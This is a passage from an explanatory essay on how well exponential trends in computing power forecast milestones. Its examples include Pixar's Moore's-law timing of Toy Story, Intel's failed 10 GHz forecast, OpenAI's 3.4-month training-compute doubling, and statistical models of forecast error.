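That requires 60-fold growth, or 5.9 doublings. At 18 months each, the doublings take almost nine years. If the visit took place in 1979, Smith's last year there, six months' work could have produced 90 minutes of film by about 1988. *Toy Story* came out seven years after that, with far more demanding pictures than Emshwiller's film.

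By 1980 Smith and Catmull were working for George Lucas's company, Lucasfilm, and a competitor had just spent $10 million on a Cray-1 supercomputer. Catmull's team calculated that animating a whole film would take 100 Cray-1s, at a cost of $1 billion, according to Isegoria's *The “think slow” part of Pixar planning started before Pixar even existed* (2026), which quotes a book by David Epstein. The table shows how quickly that cost should have fallen at three doubling times.

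| Doubling time | Cost in 1986 | Cost in 1991 | Cost in 1995 | Cost reaches $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $16 million | $0.5 million | $0.03 million | 1986–87 |
| 18 months | $63 million | $6 million | $1 million | 1990 |
| 24 months | $125 million | $22 million | $5.5 million | 1993 |

The last column assumes that a studio could spend as much on a whole film as the competitor had spent on one Cray. With that budget, all three doubling times give a date within about four years of Disney's offer. The estimate of K was specific, and the target was only 6.6 doublings away.

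Smith told the physicist Sean Carroll in 2025 that by the time the group was preparing to leave Lucasfilm, it knew it needed five more years of Moore's law. Pixar started in 1986, and Disney made its offer in about 1991, which Smith called "almost right on cue". At 18 months per doubling, the price of the 100 Crays would have fallen from $63 million to $6 million in those five years.

This is good evidence that the forecast worked, but both men were recalling it decades later, and people tend to remember the forecasts that came true. Smith at first dated Disney's offer to 1984 or 1985, then corrected himself. The offer also depended on Disney's trust in Pixar, which came from an earlier project to computerize Disney's hand-drawn animation.

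Moore's law also couldn't predict whether Smith and Catmull would have enough money to wait for faster computers. They tried 45 ways to finance their company before Steve Jobs invested. Pixar then failed as a hardware business, and Jobs kept it running by putting in more money in exchange for the employees' shares.

### What the estimate was good for

In 1980, Catmull's team mainly learned from the estimate that it was too early to try. They decided not to worry about the competitor, because they had many other problems to solve first.

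One was motion blur. A film camera's shutter stays open for a moment, so moving objects smear slightly across each frame, and computer animation jitters without that smear. Catmull held a contest to find an efficient way to simulate it, and lost to a colleague. Smith told Spicer that they could never have made the film without the winning method. He thought their main rivals had made a mistake by buying a Cray. The rivals also hadn't removed the jagged edges from their pictures.

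The team also set a standard for picture quality, calculating that a sequence as good as *Star Wars* would need five million pixels and 80 million "micropolygons" (tiny pieces of surface) per frame, or 16 per pixel. The computer-generated frames in *The Last Starfighter* (1984) averaged 250,000 polygons, according to Isegoria. Reaching 80 million would take a 320-fold increase, or 8.3 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, films should have reached that number in 1996 or 1997.

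In his 2002 essay, Smith still called 80 million polygons the threshold of "reality" and expected the average frame to reach it in another five to ten years. That would be 23 to 28 years after *The Last Starfighter*, about twice as long as the calculation gives, though the sources may not count polygons in quite the same way. Smith described the best digital films of the time as clearly cartoons. Pixar had therefore made a fully digital film without reaching the picture quality it had once planned for. Toys were a good subject for such a film because they didn't have to look human.

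### What faster machines would and would not fix

Smith's 1998 essay divided the remaining problems in computer graphics into those that faster machines would solve and those they wouldn't.

He was confident that faster computers would make three-dimensional graphics commonplace and improve the crude pictures in his children's video games. They largely did. SIGGRAPH's *Do We Have Enough Shaders?* (2024), from the organization behind the main computer-graphics conference, reports that games can now trace rays of light in real time, which developers had pursued for over four decades. Raw speed wasn't enough, though, so Nvidia's software renders each image at a lower resolution and uses AI to produce the full-size picture.

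Smith was less accurate about algorithms. He thought new ones were bringing diminishing returns, though he added that he would probably be proved wrong. But according to the textbook *Physically Based Rendering*, researchers found much more efficient ways to simulate light, film studios adopted them during the 2000s, and Pixar eventually rewrote its rendering software to use them.

He expected controlling a character's movements to remain a problem even as computers got faster. Woody and Buzz, the main characters of *Toy Story*, had about 700 controls each, for movements such as raising an eyebrow. He estimated that a humanlike character would need thousands, and in 2002 he raised this to perhaps tens of thousands for the face alone. A faster computer can redraw such a face in less time, but an animator still has to decide how it should move. *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within*, a 2001 film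 with realistic digital actors, took 200 people four years and cost $115 million, according to Discover.

In 2002, Smith nevertheless predicted that within 20 years a digital human, driven by a real actor, would replace the appearance of a lead actor throughout a live-action film. This would take at least 10,000 times more computing power for the same budget, an increase that would take 20 years if computing power grew tenfold every five years. If it doubled only every two years, the same increase would take until about 2028.

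The essay's only explanation for the 10,000 is that it is the increase 20 years would bring. Catmull's 100 Crays, by contrast, came from an estimate of the work involved. In the same year Smith told UPI that nobody had any idea how to make digital actors convincing in close-up.

Two years after Smith's deadline, Tim Sweeney, head of Epic Games, told the SIGGRAPH conference that even an infinitely fast graphics chip could not produce humans indistinguishable from real ones, because the algorithms for faces, movement and dialogue were not good enough. He thought AI trained on recordings of people might supply better algorithms by the end of the decade, perhaps without chips faster than those of 2024. If he is right, no one could have predicted when computers would produce such humans by estimating K.

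Smith had hoped for a shortcut that would avoid building a model and working its controls directly. AI video generators provide one, but controlling the result is still hard, as the long prompts and many retakes for *Hell Grind* show.

### Blinn's law

Jim Blinn, a pioneer of computer graphics, observed in the 1980s that the time it takes to render a picture from a finished three-dimensional scene stays constant as technology advances. Studios use faster computers to render more complicated scenes instead of finishing sooner.

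A simple calculation shows why. If a studio spreads its computers evenly over a film, each frame can have

hours per frame = number of computers × hours available ÷ number of frames.

A studio with 100 computers and one year to render 100,000 frames can spend 8.8 hours of computer time on each frame. That figure doesn't depend on how fast the computers are. If they become ten times faster, the studio can still spend 8.8 hours on each frame, and its artists can use ten times as much computation.

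Sources disagree about how long each frame of *Toy Story* took to compute. Smith gives an average of seven hours. The blog Memex quotes the writer Chris Anderson, who heard from a friend at Pixar that it was two. Smith had left Pixar before the film was finished, so he wasn't necessarily better informed. The two figures may refer to different computers or count different parts of the work.

Smith's figures for the sequel come close to Blinn's law. A frame of *Toy Story 2*, released four years after *Toy Story*, took about five hours to render. Under Smith's rule, computers would have become 6.3 times faster in those four years, so a frame from the first film would have taken 67 minutes. The work per frame must therefore have grown by a factor of about 4.5.

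*Cars*, released in 2006, may have gone further, with an average frame time of 15 hours. Anderson posed the frame time as a quiz question, with 30 minutes, one hour, two hours and 15 hours as the possible answers. He called the answer surprising, and his hint that designers' ambitions always expand to fill the available computing power fits 15 hours best.

Smith's rule gives a 100-fold increase in computer speed over ten years, which would cut the rendering time of a two-hour *Toy Story* frame to 72 seconds. A 300-fold increase would cut it to 24 seconds. If a frame of *Cars* really took 15 hours, it needed 750 times as much computation as the *Toy Story* frame in the first case and 2,250 times as much in the second. Even if it took only two hours, it needed 100 or 300 times as much.

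For *Monsters University* (2013), Pixar had 2,000 machines with 24,000 cores and still took two years to render the film, according to No Film School's *What We Can Learn from Pixar's 24,000-Core Supercomputer*. Two years on 2,000 machines is 35 million machine-hours, or at most about 240 for each frame of a 100-minute film. The real average was probably much lower, because Pixar renders several films on the same machines. At seven hours a frame, all of *Toy Story* would have taken about 800,000 machine-hours.

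The extra computation went into things viewers could see, such as more strands of hair and more reflections of light between surfaces. Viewers got used to the improvements. Blinn (1998), in *Keynote Address*, remembered a 1980 film of computer-generated mountains that had looked too good to be a computer image. By 1998 people could tell it was computer-generated, because their expectations had risen. Drawing any face had once been an achievement, but by then the face had to be really good.

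Blinn also made fun of people who asked when synthetic actors would be indistinguishable from real ones. He predicted it would happen at 3 p.m. on April 23, 2000.

### Fixed and moving targets

A forecaster can use Moore's law to estimate when computers will reach a fixed target. American Scientist gives an average of about 23,000 seconds per frame for one animated film and notes that video gamers want the same quality at 60 frames per second. That requires a speedup of 23,000 × 60 = 1.4 million, or 20.4 doublings, which would take about 31 years at 18 months each. Better algorithms could shorten that time without changing the target.

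If gamers instead want their games to look as good as the newest films, the target moves. Let D be the doubling time of computing power and S the time in which the standard itself doubles, measured by the computation it takes to meet it. Each year computing power gains 1/D doublings and the standard gains 1/S, so the wait becomes

T = log₂(K) / (1/D − 1/S).

Suppose computing power doubles every 18 months and a target requires 100 times what is available today. Computers will reach it in ten years if the requirement stays fixed, or in 20 years if the requirement doubles every three years. If the requirement also doubles every 18 months, they will never reach it. Between *Toy Story* and *Cars*, the computing work per frame may have grown even faster than computer speed.

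Forecasts of AI video involve both fixed and moving targets. A clip length of 90 minutes is a fixed target. The Manifold question on *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* requires a film "comparable to a big-budget studio film", a standard that may rise because studios can use the same new tools.

### Where the comparison with AI video breaks down

A renderer works on a scene that people have already specified. Artists draw storyboards, build the characters and sets, choose the surfaces, and place the lights and cameras. Animators then decide how everything moves before the computer calculates the frames. The specified scene determines a correct picture, and more computation brings the result closer to it. With current studio methods, artists mainly choose how many light samples to take per pixel, and quadrupling the samples halves the remaining noise.

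A video generator has to invent most of the scene. A prompt that asks for a woman reading a letter doesn't specify her face, the room or how she reacts, and a cleaner picture doesn't help if her reaction is wrong for the story. Moore's law could predict when *Toy Story* would be feasible because people supplied the story and the acting, and the team could estimate how much computing the remaining work would take.

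Alexander Schure, who owned the New York Institute of Technology, had wanted something closer to generating a film from a prompt. Smith told Spicer that Schure expected to turn on the computers and fire his animators. Smith had to explain to him that computers could take over only the routine work. When Disney later computerized its hand-drawn animation with Pixar's help, a film needed about 150 people instead of about 300.

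A forecast that training compute for video will keep doubling every six months also assumes that companies will keep spending more on it. Smith and Catmull's plan would have worked with a constant budget, because they could rely on the chip industry to make the same computation cheaper, at a rate equivalent to 1.6× a year.

A forecaster can also be too pessimistic about problems that computing power doesn't seem to solve. In 2002 Smith argued that machines could not simulate acting until someone understood consciousness and emotion. Video models built without that understanding now generate people who talk, laugh and cry, although few viewers would call it good acting. In 2025 Smith told Carroll that nobody had foreseen this kind of AI.

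Smith also told Carroll that people can see only about one tenfold increase into the future. Beyond that, he could calculate how much faster computers would be, but not how different the world would feel. His successful forecast in the mid-1980s covered one tenfold increase, and his forecast of a digital lead actor covered four. If compute for AI video doubles every six months, a tenfold increase takes only 20 months.

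## When have trends in computing power ended early?

Processor clock speeds leveled off near 4 GHz in the mid-2000s, although Intel had planned for 10 GHz. AI training compute stopped doubling every 3.4 months at about the time OpenAI published that figure. Tests on dozens of other technologies suggest that errors this large are normal when forecasters extend a fast trend from a few years of data.

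### Why smaller transistors stopped making faster chips

A processor works in steps timed by a clock, and a 1 GHz processor takes a billion steps a second. For decades, each new generation of chips had both more transistors and a faster clock. Robert Dennard and his colleagues explained in 1974 why this was possible, and the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) sets out their results. If engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by a factor k, typically 1.4 per generation, then

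- k² times as many transistors fit in the same area,
- each one can switch k times as often, and
- each switch takes 1/k³ as much energy.

Multiplying the three gives the heat from a given area, which stays constant because k² × k × 1/k³ = 1. This result is known as Dennard scaling. Each generation could therefore have twice as many transistors and a 40% faster clock without running hotter.

Most of the energy saving comes from the lower voltage, because the energy of each switch depends on the voltage squared. If engineers shrink the transistor but leave the voltage alone, each switch takes 1/k as much energy instead of 1/k³. The heat from the same area then increases by a factor of k², or about two, with every generation.

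By the early 2000s, engineers could not lower the supply voltage much further. A transistor turns on above a threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage. But transistors with a low threshold leak current when they should be off, and Horowitz (2014) attributes the slowdown in voltage cuts to this leakage. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the practical minimum at about 1 volt. An insulating layer in each transistor also leaked once it was less than seven atoms thick.

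Chips were already hot, because designers had divided the work into shorter steps to raise clock speeds faster than Dennard's rule allowed. Air cooling can remove about 130 watts, according to the National Research Council. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* gives 115 watts for a 2004 Pentium 4 that ran at close to 4 GHz. Reaching 10 GHz by shrinking that chip's transistors at the same voltage would have multiplied its clock speed by about 2.5 and its heat by 2.5², to roughly 700 watts.

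### Intel's 10 GHz forecast

Bekker (2000) reported in *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race* that Intel expected to build 10 GHz processors with more than 400 million transistors within five to ten years. Its new Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors and ran at 1.5 GHz, according to AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*. Going from 1.5 to 10 GHz takes 2.7 doublings. Clock speeds had been doubling about every two years, which would have brought 10 GHz in mid-2006. Because the forecast allowed up to ten years, it could have been met even if growth had slowed.

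Other forecasts from Intel went further. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, predicted a billion transistors and 20 to 30 GHz for 2010. Four months later Intel (2001) announced that it would reach a billion transistors and nearly 20 GHz in about 2007.

The transistor forecasts held up well. In the mid-2000s Intel was selling a processor with 410 million transistors and had demonstrated one with 1.7 billion. Semiconductor Engineering compared the 2004 Pentium 4 with an Intel chip from about a decade later. The transistor count had grown from about 125 million to 1.4 billion, but the newer chip's top speed was only 4.4 GHz.

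Intel had previously made the opposite mistake and underestimated clock speed. Gelsinger recalled that in 1989 the company forecast a processor for 2000 with 50 million transistors and a clock speed of over 250 MHz. The Pentium 4 had close to that number of transistors but ran six times as fast. In *The Future of Microprocessors*, Yu (1996) made a more accurate forecast of 4 GHz for 2006. Around the same time, according to Court Technology Bulletin (2011), Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, predicted 10 GHz for 2011. Both forecasts extended the same trend, but Grove's was for a date after the trend had ended.

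Gelsinger's paper also gave a good reason to doubt his forecast. He calculated that if the trends continued through 2008, the power processors used would be "prohibitively large for any practical application". He suggested putting several processors on one chip instead. In November 2001, Intel (2001) announced new transistor designs to deal with heat and said the industry had "only recently begun to identify" the technical barriers.

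The forecasts assumed that smaller transistors would allow more transistors on a chip and a faster clock, and that a faster clock would make programs run faster. Only the step from smaller transistors to a faster clock failed. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to build several processor cores into each chip, which helps when a program can divide its work among the cores. Neural network calculations are unusually easy to divide, so AI developers could keep increasing their computing power by using more chips at once.

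### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) measured how fast the compute used to train the largest AI systems was growing. Its chart covers 15 systems, from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that popularized deep learning, to the game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017. OpenAI chose well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail to estimate how much. Along the line of best fit, compute doubled every 3.4 months, and training AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet.

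The researchers measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to about 10^20 FLOP. Where they could, they counted the operations needed to train a system. Otherwise they multiplied the rated speed of its chips by the training time, usually assuming that training used a third of that speed. For AlexNet, the two methods gave close results of 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

The compute estimates in "AI and Compute" were meant to be accurate within a factor of two to three. An error that large matters little to the trend, because a 300,000-fold increase is 18.2 doublings and a factor of three is only 1.6.

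The choice of period matters more. At the start of the period, AlexNet trained for less than a week on two graphics chips. Few AI researchers used such chips then, so developers could at first increase compute enormously just by buying more existing hardware. At the end of the period, AlphaGo Zero spent most of its training compute playing games to generate its own data, and Epoch AI treats it as an outlier. It used about 1,740 petaflop/s-days (0.0058 × 300,000). GPT-3 used 3,640 in 2020, only about twice as much after two and a half years.

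OpenAI's researchers did not forecast when the trend would end. They warned that past trends can't show how long growth will last, and that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency. But they thought the trend could continue for several more years with enough economic incentive, and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop in the short term.

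"AI and Compute" underestimated how soon cost would limit the trend. It estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, compared with world hardware spending of $1 trillion a year, and concluded that absolute limits were "far away". Going from $5 million to $1 trillion requires 17.6 doublings, which would take only five years at 3.4 months each if hardware prices stayed the same.

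### The objection from cost

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, pointed out within two months that training runs would quickly become unaffordable if they kept growing so fast. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calculated when this would happen by extending the 3.4-month doubling trend and using Google's rental price for AI chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day.

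| Cost of the largest training run | Date on the trend line |
|---|---|
| $450 million | End of 2021 |
| $3.5 billion, the cost of the National Ignition Facility | October 2022 |
| $13.25 billion, the cost of finding the Higgs boson | May 2023 |
| About $450 billion, Apollo's yearly share of the economy today | October 2024 |
| US gross domestic product | June 2026 |

Even if the price of computing halved every two years, the cost would exceed US GDP by May 2027, only 11 months later than if the price stayed the same. The supply of chips set a similar limit. Lohn and Musser estimated that by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every cloud data center for three years. If there were ten times as many chips as they counted, that limit would come only a year later.

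They also thought the slowdown had probably begun, because GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the 20,000 petaflop/s-days that the trend line predicted for the largest model at the time. They were right that the 3.4-month trend was ending, but their expectation that future progress would rely less on scaling up compute has held up less well. Grok 4, released five years after GPT-3, used about 1,600 times as much training compute.

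Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* later put the doubling time since the start of deep learning at about six months, and also argued that such growth couldn't last for many years. Epoch's researchers have suggested a possible explanation for the slowdown they found around 2018, though they are not confident in it. Early experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, but beyond about 10^22 FLOP developers needed large dedicated clusters.

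### How far the line overshot

AlphaGo Zero's 1,740 petaflop/s-days equal about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepMind published it in October 2017, about 93 months before xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. At 3.4 months per doubling, that is enough time for 27.3 doublings, a 160-million-fold increase. A forecaster would have expected the largest training run in July 2025 to use

1.5 × 10^23 × 2^27.3 ≈ 2.4 × 10^31 FLOP.

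Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so the forecast would have been almost 50,000 times too high. The error looks smaller in years, since the trend line reaches Grok 4's compute after 11.7 doublings, in February 2021, about four and a half years too early.

Much of that error comes from starting at AlphaGo Zero. Tracing Lohn and Musser's version of the trend back from GPT-3's release gives about 34 petaflop/s-days for October 2017, a fiftieth of what AlphaGo Zero used. The table shows how the forecast changes with the starting point and the doubling time.

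| Starting point | Doubling time | Forecast for July 2025 | Compared with Grok 4 | Reaches Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3.4 months | 2.4 × 10^31 FLOP | 50,000× too high | February 2021 |
| Lohn and Musser's trend line | 3.4 months | 4.7 × 10^29 FLOP | 1,000× too high | September 2022 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 6 months | 6.7 × 10^27 FLOP | 13× too high | August 2023 |
| GPT-3 | 6 months | 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP | A quarter too low | September 2025 |

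The last forecast is excellent, but it benefits from hindsight. In 2020, nobody could have known that six months was the right doubling time or that GPT-3 was a better starting point than AlphaGo Zero.

### How wrong are such forecasts usually?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested forecasting formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer. Each technology had 10 to 39 years of cost and production records. The researchers fitted each formula only to data from before a chosen past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened next.

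Two of the formulas did about equally well: a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every time total production to date doubles. They gave similar forecasts because production usually grew exponentially too, doubling at regular intervals. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

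If production suddenly slowed, costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law but would fall more slowly under Wright's law. The data contained too few such slowdowns to show which law is right. A doubling-time forecast resembles Moore's law because it depends only on time, so it doesn't account for a company such as OpenAI deciding to stop selling video.

Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors grow faster at longer time horizons. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rises by about 2.5% a year. Using data ending in 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of about a factor of five.

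Farmer and Lafond derived the random-walk formula for how such errors grow. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, such as nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Dropping them probably makes forecasting look somewhat easier than it is, since someone partway through a trend doesn't know whether it will last long enough to be included.

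In their model, the logarithm of cost changes by a steady amount each year, plus a random shock. The forecaster estimates the steady amount by averaging m past yearly changes. That average is the last value minus the first, divided by m, so the values in between have no effect. One unusual system at either end, such as AlphaGo Zero, can therefore distort the forecast.

The full formula for the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is

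(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

measured in units of the squared size of a typical yearly shock, as estimated from the same data. The first factor allows for error in that estimate. It is 1.15 with 16 yearly changes and 3 with four. Companies including Meta and Google first showed text-to-video models in late 2022, so a video forecaster has about four yearly changes at most. Taking the square root gives the typical error as a multiple of the estimated yearly shock.

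| Years ahead | Four yearly changes | Sixteen yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 4.3 |

Farmer and Lafond checked the model against more than 6,000 forecasts, each based on only five yearly changes. Errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks persist, so one unusually good year tends to follow another. Using more past data reduced the errors, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they tested. At the longest horizons, progress was usually slightly slower than forecast.

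They also found that faster trends are less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, the typical yearly shock was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. A quantity that doubles every year improves by 0.69 a year, so its typical shock is 0.55, about 80% of the yearly improvement.

Suppose some measure of AI video has doubled every year for four years. A forecaster who extends the trend by five years will expect 32-fold growth. With a shock of 0.55, and allowing for shocks that persist, the typical error is a factor of ten, so actual growth of threefold or 300-fold would be an ordinary miss. If the measure later keeps doubling yearly, a tenfold error puts the forecast date off by more than three years. Sixteen years of data would reduce the typical error only to a factor of six, because new shocks keep occurring.

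The same calculation makes the overshoot from AlphaGo Zero much less surprising. With five yearly changes, a 3.4-month doubling time and a forecast 7.7 years ahead, the typical error is also a factor of about 50,000, though the close match is a coincidence. Farmer and Lafond studied costs rather than compute, and training compute grew almost three times as fast as the fastest-improving technology in their data. Even so, a forecaster who used their model in 2018 would have known that the forecast for 2025 was almost worthless.

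### Trends that outlasted expectations

Betting against an exponential trend has often been a mistake. Gelsinger calculated that the number of transistors on Intel's leading processors had doubled every 1.96 years over three decades, and the number kept growing after clock speeds stopped rising. The inflation-adjusted price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Farmer and Lafond found clear breaks in some of the trends they studied, but not enough to make forecasting useless.

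Transistors and solar modules became cheaper as their trends continued, so customers could buy more of them and manufacturers had a reason to invest in further improvements. But the largest AI training runs became more expensive. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5-fold a year. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two to four years, as Lohn and Musser assumed, developers have to multiply their budgets by eight to ten every year. At today's slower six-month doubling time, budgets only have to triple each year, so the trend can last longer.

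Engineers also had several ways to keep increasing transistor counts. In 2001, Intel expected its 2007 chips to need a new insulating material, and according to The Shape of Code, the industry switched to compounds such as hafnium oxide in 2007. Raising clock speeds without producing more heat depended heavily on lowering the voltage, and no new material fully replaced that method.

In both failures, people could foresee a limit by extrapolating a side effect of the trend, which was heat for clock speeds and cost for AI training. Gelsinger's power calculation appeared several years before clock speeds stopped rising, and Carey's warning about cost came within two months of OpenAI's article. But such a limit gives only the latest date a trend can end. GPT-3 was already well below the 3.4-month trend line in 2020, six years before the cost of a training run would have reached US GDP.
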